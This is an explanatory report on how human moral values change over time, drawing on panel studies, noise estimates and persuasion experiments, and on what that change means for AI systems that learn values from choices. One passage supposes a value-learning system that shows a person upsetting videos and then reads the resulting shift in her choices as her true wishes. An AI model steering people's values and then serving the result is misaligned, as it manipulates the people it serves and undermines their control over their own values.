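# How people's moral values change, and what this means for AI systems that learn values and respect meta-preferences

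## What are meta-preferences, and why does value change matter to a system that learns values?

A moral value is a broad standard, such as fairness, loyalty or concern for the suffering of animals, that guides a person's judgments across many situations. Most people revise these standards during their lives, after arguments, after new experiences and under pressure from the people around them. They also have wishes about how they will change. Someone may hope to become more patient, for example, or fear becoming callous. Philosophers and economists call such a wish a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences or values, including how they may change.

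Value change matters in practice because of value learning, in which an AI system (a learner, for short) infers what a person values from choices, ratings or statements and then acts on the result. Value learning is a large part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. A learner relies on what it inferred about the person at a particular time. If the person's values later change, somebody has to decide whether the learner should follow, and that decision is harder if the learner helped cause the change.

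### A running case

Joan, a hypothetical but fairly ordinary person, eats meat most days and enjoys it. If asked, she says factory farming is wrong, though the thought doesn't trouble her much when she eats. She wishes it troubled her more. She would also be angry to discover that someone had secretly manipulated her feelings, with doctored footage or a news feed arranged to make her feel guilty, even if she ended up caring about animals as she had hoped.

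Joan shows a preference when she ranks lamb above lentils at lunch. Her verdict that factory farming is wrong is a moral judgment about a particular practice. That judgment reflects a value, concern for animals, which she holds weakly. If she held it more strongly, it would show up in her shopping, her vote on farm subsidies, and whether she stops for an injured bird. Her wish to care more about animals is a meta-preference, and so is her objection to manipulation.

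These attitudes can change separately. If the price of lamb doubles, Joan may switch to lentils without any change in her values. She could also come to care much more about animals but keep eating lamb out of habit. Anyone who infers her values only from her lunch orders will be wrong in both cases.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which describes how people have desires about their desires. Frankfurt's standard example is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants not to want it. Lecture notes from MIT contrast this unwilling addict with what Frankfurt called a wanton, who may be torn between taking the drug and leaving it but has no view about which desire should win. Joan is not a wanton about meat, because she has a view about which of her desires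 should win, even though that desire is losing.

In 1974 the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey extended this idea to the theory of choice by including preferences among the things a person ranks. One objection is that a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences they already have. If Joan ranks lamb above lentils, all things considered, then she should now see becoming someone who orders lentils as a loss. The objection is strongest if a single ranking sums up everything Joan cares about.

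The economist Amartya Sen challenged that assumption in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He doubted that a single ordering could describe a person's welfare, choices and moral opinions, and proposed a ranking of rankings. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, illustrates this with the remark "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". The speaker prefers a ranking that puts the vegetarian dish above lamb to one that puts lamb first. Such a wish can also affect what a person does. Joan may order lentils one evening because she wants to be a person who orders lentils, even though she still likes lamb better.

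That possibility undermines a standard inference in economics. The theory of revealed preference holds that if a person takes one option when another was available, an observer may conclude that the person does not prefer the other. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) shows that when a choice can come from either self-centered motives or reasoned, moral ones, each pattern of choice fits several combinations of underlying rankings, so the choice alone doesn't show which combination produced it. Sen had already concluded that an observer needs introspection and discussion, as well as a record of what people chose, to find out about commitments of this kind.

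### The result of a change and the way it comes about

Joan wants to care more about animals, but she doesn't want anyone to trick her into it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reserves "meta-preference" for a preference about which preferences to have, like Joan's first wish, and calls a preference about how one's preferences form, like her second, a "preference-change preference". For simplicity, this report uses "meta-preference" for both and says, where it matters, whether the wish concerns the result or the process.

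A system that knew only which values Joan wants to end up with, and not how she wants her values to change, could treat manipulating her as acceptable, since manipulation might be the quickest way to give her what she wants. Joan can also approve of the process but not the result. Suppose she reads a careful philosophical defense of meat-eating and comes to care less about animals. She doesn't object to the process, because she thinks people should change their minds by reading arguments, but she had hoped to avoid the result.

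Franklin and colleagues hold that the process by which preferences change matters even when the result is welcome. They cite an account on which subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand. A change is legitimate if a learner ought to follow it because of how it came about, and which processes meet that standard is a large question. Joan's case shows part of the difficulty. If somebody manipulates her into caring about animals, she may well be glad of it afterwards, but her gladness is a product of the manipulation. Approval before a change (prior endorsement) and approval after it (later endorsement) can conflict, and a learner that waits for later endorsement will nearly always get it.

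But remembering how they came to hold a value can make someone stop approving of it. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retell the philosopher Elijah Millgram's story about a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories he has to sell. After he is laid off, he is offered a car with all of them fitted, but he remembers how he came to like them and chooses not to act on that desire. Millgram concluded that a desire acquired at will is not genuine. That seems too strong in Joan's case, because she might deliberately visit an animal sanctuary hoping to be moved and have no reason afterwards to disown what she felt.

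A system could instead ignore Joan's actual wishes and serve the ones she would have after calm reflection, with full information and plenty of time, which is roughly how many fields define a person's true interests. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Whoever picks them has already taken a view on how a person should change. Somebody else might feel that her own real preferences come out when she is moved, standing in a lambing shed, and that reading statistics in a quiet room dulls them.

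But the same paper also cautions against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Joan's wish to care more is only a passing thought she has twice a year, a learner that emptied her fridge because of it would serve her badly.

### How a learner fits a reward function to choices

Most value learning starts by assuming that some reward function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is for the person, lies behind what the person does. The learner cannot see the scores. It sees choices: Joan took the lamb, or a paid rater picked the first of two chatbot answers. To get from choices to scores it needs a rule connecting them, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, known as Boltzmann rationality:

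P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected score of that choice, and β measures how reliably they pick the option with the higher expected score. They choose at random when β = 0 and get closer to always taking the best option as β grows. The learner searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, then acts to bring about outcomes that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the scores from observed behavior, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, infers them from people's comparisons between pairs of outputs.

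This goes wrong when the person changes. With only two dishes, the ratio of lamb orders to lentil orders equals exp(β·Δ), where Δ is the score of lamb minus the score of lentils. Suppose Joan takes lamb at 80 of her first 100 lunches. The ratio is 4, so β·Δ is about 1.39, and the learner correctly infers that she favors lamb. Over the following months she comes to care about animals, and she takes lamb at only 20 of the next 100 lunches, which on their own would give −1.39. If the learner fits a single function to all 200 lunches, β·Δ is zero, which implies that Joan is indifferent between the dishes or picks at random. The data determine only the product, so they can't distinguish these two explanations, and neither was ever true of her. More lunches in the same proportions would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

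Using only Joan's first hundred lunches avoids the muddle but causes lock-in: the learner keeps serving her lamb after she has stopped wanting it. If it uses only her latest lunches, it keeps up with her, but it also treats the effects of its own influence as evidence about what she wants. For example, if it shows her upsetting videos and her orders shift to lentils, the new orders appear to confirm that she wanted lentils. There is active dispute about what a learner should aim at instead.

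Learning a person's values from behavior is hard even when those values don't change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that behavior alone is not enough to separate what a person wants from how well the person pursues it, and that favoring simpler explanations does not remove the ambiguity. Joan's first hundred lunches could be those of a woman who likes lamb or of a woman who wants to eat lentils and keeps giving in. Her meta-preference makes the second explanation a real possibility, and a system that never asks about it has no way to choose between the two.

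*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how widespread the fixed picture is. It reviews 94 papers on value alignment. The review started with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems from human preferences, gathered work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the papers in which values were a central concern. Two annotators read each one. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences to stand in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximization, which means building systems to make a score as high as possible.

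Smart and colleagues also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static. This figure is much less reliable than their others. Annotators agreed on the question only 51% of the time, compared with about 85% for the question about preferences, and the rubric classed a paper as static even if it merely left change unexplained. The sample is also skewed, since papers that cite the founding works of RLHF were always likely to maximize a reward. Still, Kanwal and Tran likewise write that most approaches treat preferences as fixed targets, despite extensive evidence that people form them partly through interaction with technology. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for richer models that can distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences.

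Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can treat a person's values as fixed if it deals with them briefly and on a narrow task. A program that checks Joan's arithmetic can safely ignore her moral development, but an assistant that shops, cooks and plans for her over ten years needs to take it into account.

### Better-informed preferences and changed values

What Joan orders can change without any change in what she values. Preferences often rest on beliefs. For example, a person who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities may stop buying it if they no longer believe it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes belief-driven preference change from change in a person's basic evaluations, and presents a model of the belief-driven kind, again by Jeffrey. In this model, each fully described outcome has a fixed score, and the worth of an option is the average of those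 scores, weighted by how probable the person thinks each outcome is. New information changes the probabilities but not the scores.

To use invented numbers, Joan values a lunch of lamb from a well-kept animal at 10, lamb from a badly kept one at −5, and lentils at 4. She is 90% confident that the animals are well kept, so lamb is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 to her, and she orders it. Then she reads an inspection report, and her confidence drops to 30%. Lamb is now worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so she switches to lentils, even though her values haven't changed.

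Suppose instead that there is no report. Joan is as confident as ever about the farm, but she has come to care more about animals, and lamb from a badly kept animal now scores −60. Lamb is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, a little less than lentils, so she switches. She orders the same meal in both cases, but a learner that knew her original scores could have predicted only the first switch, using the report, because in the second case her scores had changed.

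Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build their argument on this difference. When a person is only learning facts or learning what they enjoy, an AI system can aim at a single target: what the person would prefer if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach might extend to reflection, by modeling what people would want if they thought harder. It fails when values drift, when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, or when a person adapts to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the system cannot use better information to decide which to serve.

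The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that apparent changes of preference, such as addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising, are compatible with stable preferences under changing prices and incomes. If that held for moral values too, one sufficiently detailed reward function would be enough for a person's whole life. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff are skeptical, partly because models that explain every apparent change of preference as a change in belief operate under strong constraints, and partly because notions such as self-restraint make little sense unless a person's motives can really change. Joan's wish, like self-restraint, makes little sense unless her motives can change, because she already knows roughly what happens on factory farms and wants those facts to matter more to her.

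In practice, the two kinds of change usually happen together. When Joan visits a slaughterhouse, she learns things she did not know, and how much they matter to her may also change. She might be unable to say afterwards which of the two changed her mind.

### How researchers measure change

How badly a fixed reward function would serve people like Joan depends on how much they change, and over what period. In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, often years apart. This shows how individuals change, but seldom why. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different treatments, such as an argument against factory farming or a text on an unrelated subject. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment must have caused the difference.

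Researchers often express the size of such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the people who read the argument average 0.3 points higher, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who read the argument would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the argument had no effect.

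## How much do adults' values change, and how much of the measured change is noise?

Panel studies measure stability in three ways, and the same people can look stable on one measure and changeable on another. To measure rank-order stability, researchers rank people by how much they value something, such as security, rank them again years later, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is unchanged, and 0 means the old order doesn't help predict the new one. Mean-level change is change in the group's average. Researchers measure individual change either by the trend in one person's scores or by profile stability, which is how closely her ranking of her own values matches her earlier ranking.

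If everyone in Joan's town came to care more about animals by the same amount, the average would rise while rank-order stability stayed perfect. The average might not move if half of them came to care more and half less, even though their rank order had changed greatly. Anyone building a learner for Joan mostly needs to know about individual change, which is the hardest to measure because one person gives few answers and each answer contains some error.

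### What the long panels found

Most of this research uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts ten types of value into four groups: self-transcendence (care for other people and for nature), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and openness to change (independence, excitement and pleasure).

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation across nine values averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years.

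Most of the disagreement between neighboring surveys must come from things that don't accumulate, such as moods, careless answers and different readings of a word like "wisdom". If it came from lasting change, the correlation of 0.53 between neighboring surveys would have fallen to about 0.02 after six such steps (0.53^6), but it fell only to 0.44 over the twelve years. Treating all of the disagreement as noise and correcting for it gives a twelve-year correlation of about 0.83 (0.44 / 0.53). That is somewhat too high, because a few people really do change within one to three years.

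Values were less stable among younger adults. The twelve-year correlation was 0.34 among millennials, who were 21 on average in 2008, and 0.47 among baby boomers. Profile stability was also lowest among millennials (0.48, against 0.64 for boomers). Over the twelve years, millennials came to put more weight on benevolence, concern for humanity at large, independence and security, and less on excitement and power. Young people rated hedonism much higher than older people did in 2008, but no generation's average moved afterwards, so someone comparing 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds in a single survey would have wrongly concluded that people lose interest in pleasure as they age. Leijen and colleagues concluded that differences between age groups mainly reflect generation, though there is also some real change, mostly among the young.

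Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) drew a different conclusion from the same panel in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. They found few differences between generations, and found that values kept changing into late adulthood, though faster in younger people. Leijen and colleagues had kept only people who answered all seven surveys, which left 24% of the original sample and only 106 millennials. Smallenbroek and Stanciu kept 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, reasoning that people who stay in a panel for twelve years may hold unusual values. They also built the value scores differently, divided people into ten birth cohorts instead of four, and stopped in 2019 to avoid the pandemic. It is hard to say who is right, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no survey can fully separate the effects of aging, generation and historical period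 without some further assumption.

Two German panels cover longer periods. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used 18 years of data on 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathizers, and 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. In both panels, all four groups of values changed up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose, and self-enhancement fell. Openness to change declined in the general population but followed a curve among the activists. The rise in conservation should be interpreted carefully because the two questionnaires measured it differently. The activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, whereas the general population rated a happy partnership and having children. People in their twenties who come to want children more are not obviously becoming conservative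 in a sense that matters to an AI system learning their values.

Change was slower still in the United States. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 864 adults up to four times, about a year apart, on scales that set self-interest against concern for a wider community. Rank-order correlations ran from 0.69 to 0.82 over one year and from 0.54 to 0.75 over three. On average, people became less self-interested and less materialistic, but very gradually. Scores on one scale, which measures how far people treat their own interest as the main good in life, fell by 0.26 points a year out of 100. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take about 52 years, and the change over a decade would be a d of roughly 0.2, a small effect by convention.

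The American data also give weaker evidence that values become more stable with age. Stability differed between age groups on five of the eight scales, but it seldom rose steadily from people's twenties to their fifties. A third of the participants had dropped out by the last survey, which may have hidden some change.

How stable a value is may depend on how much a person cares about it, as well as on their age. According to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024), values that people rate as highly important are much more stable than values they rate lower, while personality traits show no such pattern. Joan's concern for animals is weak, so it is the kind of value most likely to change.

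### When answers change and people don't

All of these studies compare answers, and a person's answers can differ even when their values haven't changed. Suppose Joan thinks it is wrong to keep hens in cages and says so nine times out of ten. The tenth time, she is thinking about the price of eggs or misreads the question. If someone asks her twice, the chance that she gives her usual answer and then the other one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of the reverse is the same, so her two answers differ 18% of the time. In general, if a person departs from their usual answer with probability p, their two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

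In a survey of 1,000 people exactly like Joan, about 180 would seem to have changed their minds by the second round. In a third round, 81 of the 90 who had moved away from their usual answer would return to it, and 9 would repeat the unusual answer. Of the 90 who had moved toward their usual answer, 81 would repeat it and 9 would not. Half of the 180 would therefore stick with their second answer, even though nobody's view had changed.

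Noise can also look like movement in a particular direction. Suppose that concern for animals averages 4 on a seven-point scale, that answers are equally spread out in two surveys, and that the correlation between the surveys is 0.5. The best prediction of a person's second score is then

4 + 0.5 × (first score − 4)

People who scored 7 the first time will average 5.5 the second time, and people who scored 1 will average 2.5. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because many people who scored 7 usually score 5 or 6 but answered high that day, and since 7 is the top of the scale, nobody who scored 7 can have answered lower than usual. The same happens in reverse. People who score 7 in the second survey averaged 5.5 in the first, and enthusiasm wearing off over time can't explain that.

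This matters whenever someone picks people for their extreme answers. A charity that shows a film to the least concerned, those who scored 1, will see them gain 1.5 points even if the film does nothing. A comparison group chosen by the same rule but shown something else corrects for this, because noise will raise its scores by just as much. A learner that judged Joan's values by her most heated remark about farming would make the same mistake, and would conclude a week later that her views had softened. Averaging helps, because the average of four answers has half as much noise (in standard deviations) as a single answer if the errors are independent.

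### Whether changes stick

Because noise makes half of all switchers switch back on a yes-or-no question, a third round of questions can help to separate noise from lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a test on this idea to compare two pictures of how adults form opinions. In one, which they call active updating, people start from their previous answer and adjust it, and the adjustment stays:

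answer now = previous answer + new influence

In the other, settled dispositions, each person has a fixed tendency U, formed before the study began. Events can push an answer away from U for a while, but the next answer starts from U again:

answer now = U + temporary influence

The two pictures imply different things about a person's third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people have settled dispositions, the first and second answers are equally good evidence of U, so the best guess is their average. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

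E(y₃) = α + φβ·y₂ + (1 − φ)β·y₁

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers, α is a constant and β reflects how well earlier answers predict the third at all. The quantity of interest is φ, the relative weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 under settled dispositions and approaches 1 under pure updating.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same adults three times over four years, in panels running from 2006 to 2014. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40%.

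One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If every switch were noise, about half of them, or 129, would have kept their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18 as the number of people who changed for good, less than 1% of the sample. That seems to be only half the right number, because the 129 already includes half of the people who changed for good. The surplus, 18.5 before rounding, therefore points to about 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, which is still very small. Kiley and Vaisey estimated that under 1% of people changed for good on most questions and no more than 5% on any, and those estimates may also need to be doubled.

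Gay rights were an exception, as answers to all six questions on the subject showed updating during years when Barack Obama and other party leaders came out in favor of gay marriage. Support for legalizing marijuana grew in the same period, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones, and individuals showed little lasting change. Changes in party membership also lasted better than changes in how liberal or conservative people called themselves, perhaps because joining a party is a public act that other people reinforce.

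Only 22 of the 108 questions with any sign of updating showed a consistent difference by age. On 14 of these, younger people updated more, and on a few, such as whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, all evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. On the other eight, older people updated more. One of these was whether aging parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until their parents are old.

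Random error pulls φ toward 0.5, so a badly worded question can hide real updating. The test would also miss an event that moved everyone by the same amount, because the shift would be counted in α. Most of the questions are about opinions, habits and trust in institutions, and only some are about moral judgments, so the results are indirect evidence about values.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reached a similar result with a second method. It analyzed the same questions separately in each panel, giving 536 data sets, and used the pattern in all three answers instead of predicting only the last. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the data sets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favored updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a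 gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Vaisey and Kiley caution that a person with a settled disposition may still give a different answer at every interview, as long as the differences don't last.

### How much of the variation is lasting change

Four years is a short time for detecting changes in values. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used longer panels from five countries, some of which followed people for decades, and tested a model in which each person's answers could change linearly at their own rate. This model fitted better than the settled-dispositions model on 297 of 428 questions, while the settled-dispositions model fitted better on 112. No question favored active updating. Lersch concluded that people keep changing throughout life, although the lasting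 changes are small compared with the differences between people, and answers fluctuate a good deal from year to year.

The dispute is partly about what to count. With enough people and enough years, a statistical test will detect some lasting change on nearly any question, so we learn little about how far people moved by counting the questions that pass. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues make this objection to both sides, though one of those colleagues, Vaisey, is himself a party to the dispute. They point out that the average drift in Lersch's data was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

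Edelmann and colleagues used Lersch's straight-line model to divide up the variation in answers to 609 questions from seven panels. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70% of the variation, and lasting change during the study for 3 to 8%. The remaining 22 to 37% was noise or short-lived fluctuation, typically several times the share of lasting change. Lasting change was most prominent on questions whose subject had changed, such as confidence in particular leaders, and least prominent on religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. On more than 80% of the questions they compared, lasting change made up a smaller share of the variation among American college graduates than among other Americans.

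These percentages are the best available answer to how much of the measured change is noise, but they describe populations. A 5% share for lasting change could mean that nearly everyone changed slightly, or that a few people changed a lot and the rest didn't change. An AI system that assumed values were stable would do little harm in the first case, but in the second it would badly fail the people who changed. The straight-line model also handles sudden or temporary changes poorly. If Joan gave up meat for five years and then went back to it, much of that change would be counted in the 22 to 37%, along with misread questions. The method can't distinguish misreading a question from really feeling differently that month, either.

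### Choosing who gets a kidney

Panels that question people every year or two can't show how much one person's answers vary from day to day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* for a type of decision that people have proposed giving to AI systems. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes, and drinks per day before diagnosis.

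The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which ran over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions judged each of them ten times. The facts were reordered and the patients sometimes switched sides of the screen so that participants would not recognize the repeated pairs.

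The researchers measured response instability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that differed from their usual choice. On average it ranged from 6 to 20%. It was lowest when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and higher when the facts were evenly split. By the arithmetic above, someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time gives two differing answers 32% of the time. A researcher who asked only twice about a hard pair could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that about a third of such people had changed their values.

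Inattention doesn't explain all of this. Participants were less consistent on pairs that were close calls by their own standards. Those who took more facts into account were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to answer, though to a lesser degree. This looks like real hesitation, but the Boltzmann rule also implies such inconsistency for a person whose values are fixed. Under this rule, someone who picks the same patient 80% of the time has a moderate preference and acts on it with some randomness, as Joan did during her first hundred lunches.

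Keswani and colleagues then tested whether the way people decided had changed. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical model to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact, then checked how often models from different sessions made the same predictions about new pairs. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random error of a constant size would not depend on the gap, so something was shifting even within two weeks. But sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed.

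Splitting the participants at the median on both measures produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts at first, and on fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on more facts at first, and on fewer later |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on many facts, with weights that kept shifting |

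The researchers also trained AI models to predict people's choices. When they trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. When they trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors in every group than the separate models did.

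Some of this gap was unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual choice at random one time in five, a model that always predicts the usual choice will still be wrong one time in five. Another result is harder to explain by constant noise. In three of the four tests, for people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session became less accurate as they made more choices in later sessions. Either they were changing how much weight they gave to each fact, or their answers were becoming more random as they tired.

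The same uncertainty applies to the 196 people whose answers were stable and who came to rely on fewer facts. A participant might begin by weighing waiting time, children, drinking and expected years of life, and by the fourth session consider only years of life. She may have tired of the comparisons and found a shortcut, or she may have decided, after judging some two hundred pairs, that the other facts shouldn't count. Either way, she would make the same choice for every pair of patients, so more of her choices from those sessions wouldn't show which explanation is right. Her speed wouldn't either, because a shortcut and a firm principle are both quick to apply.

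An AI system that allocated kidneys on her behalf would have to determine why her answers changed. It should rely on her early answers, when she was considering everything in front of her, if she later got tired, but on her latest ones if she had thought it through. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learners need people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked those who finished all five sessions to describe how they made their decisions, but only at the end of the last session. A description of her current rule would not have shown why she had dropped the earlier one.

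## Do arguments change moral views, and do the changes last?

Knowing why a participant in the kidney study changed her answers would help a learner only if reasons change people's views. Suppose Joan reads an essay against factory farming and discusses it at an evening class. A week later she condemns the practice more firmly and buys less lamb. The argument may have persuaded her, or she may have changed her mind because she liked the teacher or noticed that everyone else in the room agreed. Surveys before and after the class would give the same results in each case.

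An experiment can separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. If Joan responds to reasons, a good argument should change her view more than a bad one from the same teacher in the same room. If she responds to the teacher, the same argument should work better from some people than from others. If the setting matters most, her view should change less when she reads the essay alone. Few experiments separate these factors so cleanly, especially among those that record what people do as well as what they say.

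### Arguments in the laboratory

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Opposing reasons led more people to switch than supporting ones did, but the effect was small, and most people kept their first answer whatever they read. They also rated the reasons for their own choice as better. Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion in Iran.

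People sometimes switch their choice without reading any argument, as the repeated kidney questions showed. The switching rate among people who read only reasons supporting their choice gives a rough estimate of how often this happens, since those reasons give them little cause to switch. Only the additional switching among people who read opposing reasons can be attributed to argument.

But these results don't show that people ignore reasons. Someone who weighed the obvious considerations before choosing has no reason to change her mind when an experimenter repeats them. The lopsided ratings could come from bias, or from people having chosen the side whose reasons they already found better. A fairer test would give participants reasons that were new to them.

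Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, got people to revise a principle without arguing against it. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever saves the most lives. The participants then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects what the principle requires. (The textbook example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs.) Agreement with the principle fell, and it was still below its original level several hours later. The counterexample works because a person can't consistently believe both that the surgeon must not kill and that one should always save the most lives, so she has to give up one of those beliefs.

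Still, the participants' values may have changed less than their answers did. Someone who agrees that one should save the most lives may never have meant to include killing patients for their organs. The dilemma would then have led her to state her values more accurately, without changing them. Answers to unrelated dilemmas could help settle this, because someone who has become less utilitarian should judge some of those differently too. Several hours is also a short follow-up, and the experiments did not measure behavior.

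*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) is the most direct laboratory test of whether reasons change moral views. Participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, which most people condemn at once but struggle to explain their objection to. Some then read a strong argument that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, and that this couple had used contraception. Others read a weak argument that more lovemaking means more love in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had to wait before answering. The groups didn't differ in how likable the speaker was or how friendly the room was, so neither can explain this pattern.

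FORRT's online record of replications lists two failed attempts to reproduce findings from *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. At least one concerned a different experiment, in which solving trick puzzles beforehand had seemed to make people more utilitarian, so it doesn't count directly against the result about arguments. But that result compares the gap between strong and weak arguments when people had time to think with the same gap when they didn't. Estimates of a difference between two differences are much noisier than estimates of a simple gap between two groups, so one experiment of this kind is weak support for a general claim about human reasoning.

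Thinking harder doesn't reliably push people in one direction either. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral rules but not to consequences. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that students in a moral philosophy course changed their views more than students in other courses, apparently because they came to trust their intuitions less. Deliberation was associated with greater confidence in their views, but not with changes in them.

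Outside experiments, reasons may explain even less of the change in people's moral answers. Rehren (2020) compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas and two moral questionnaires over time, and found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons. This is roughly what one would expect, given how much of the change in repeated answers is noise.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

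The best evidence on whether arguments change what people do comes from philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students by discussion group. For one week, some groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the others studied charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page essay by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of farmed animals, and debated it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms.

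Before the study, two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable difference, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to condemn meat-eating but say they eat it about as often.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity (d = 0.35 on the full scale). Campus dining cards recorded what 495 of the students bought. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff meant to exclude snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class on meat and stayed at 52% after the class on charity. Hardly anyone turned vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut back a little, and the reduction showed no sign of fading over the several weeks of data.

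As a second measure of behavior, the researchers sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. In each group, only 10% of those who used a voucher bought a meal without meat. Two-thirds of the vouchers went unused, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also assigned students to groups only partly at random.

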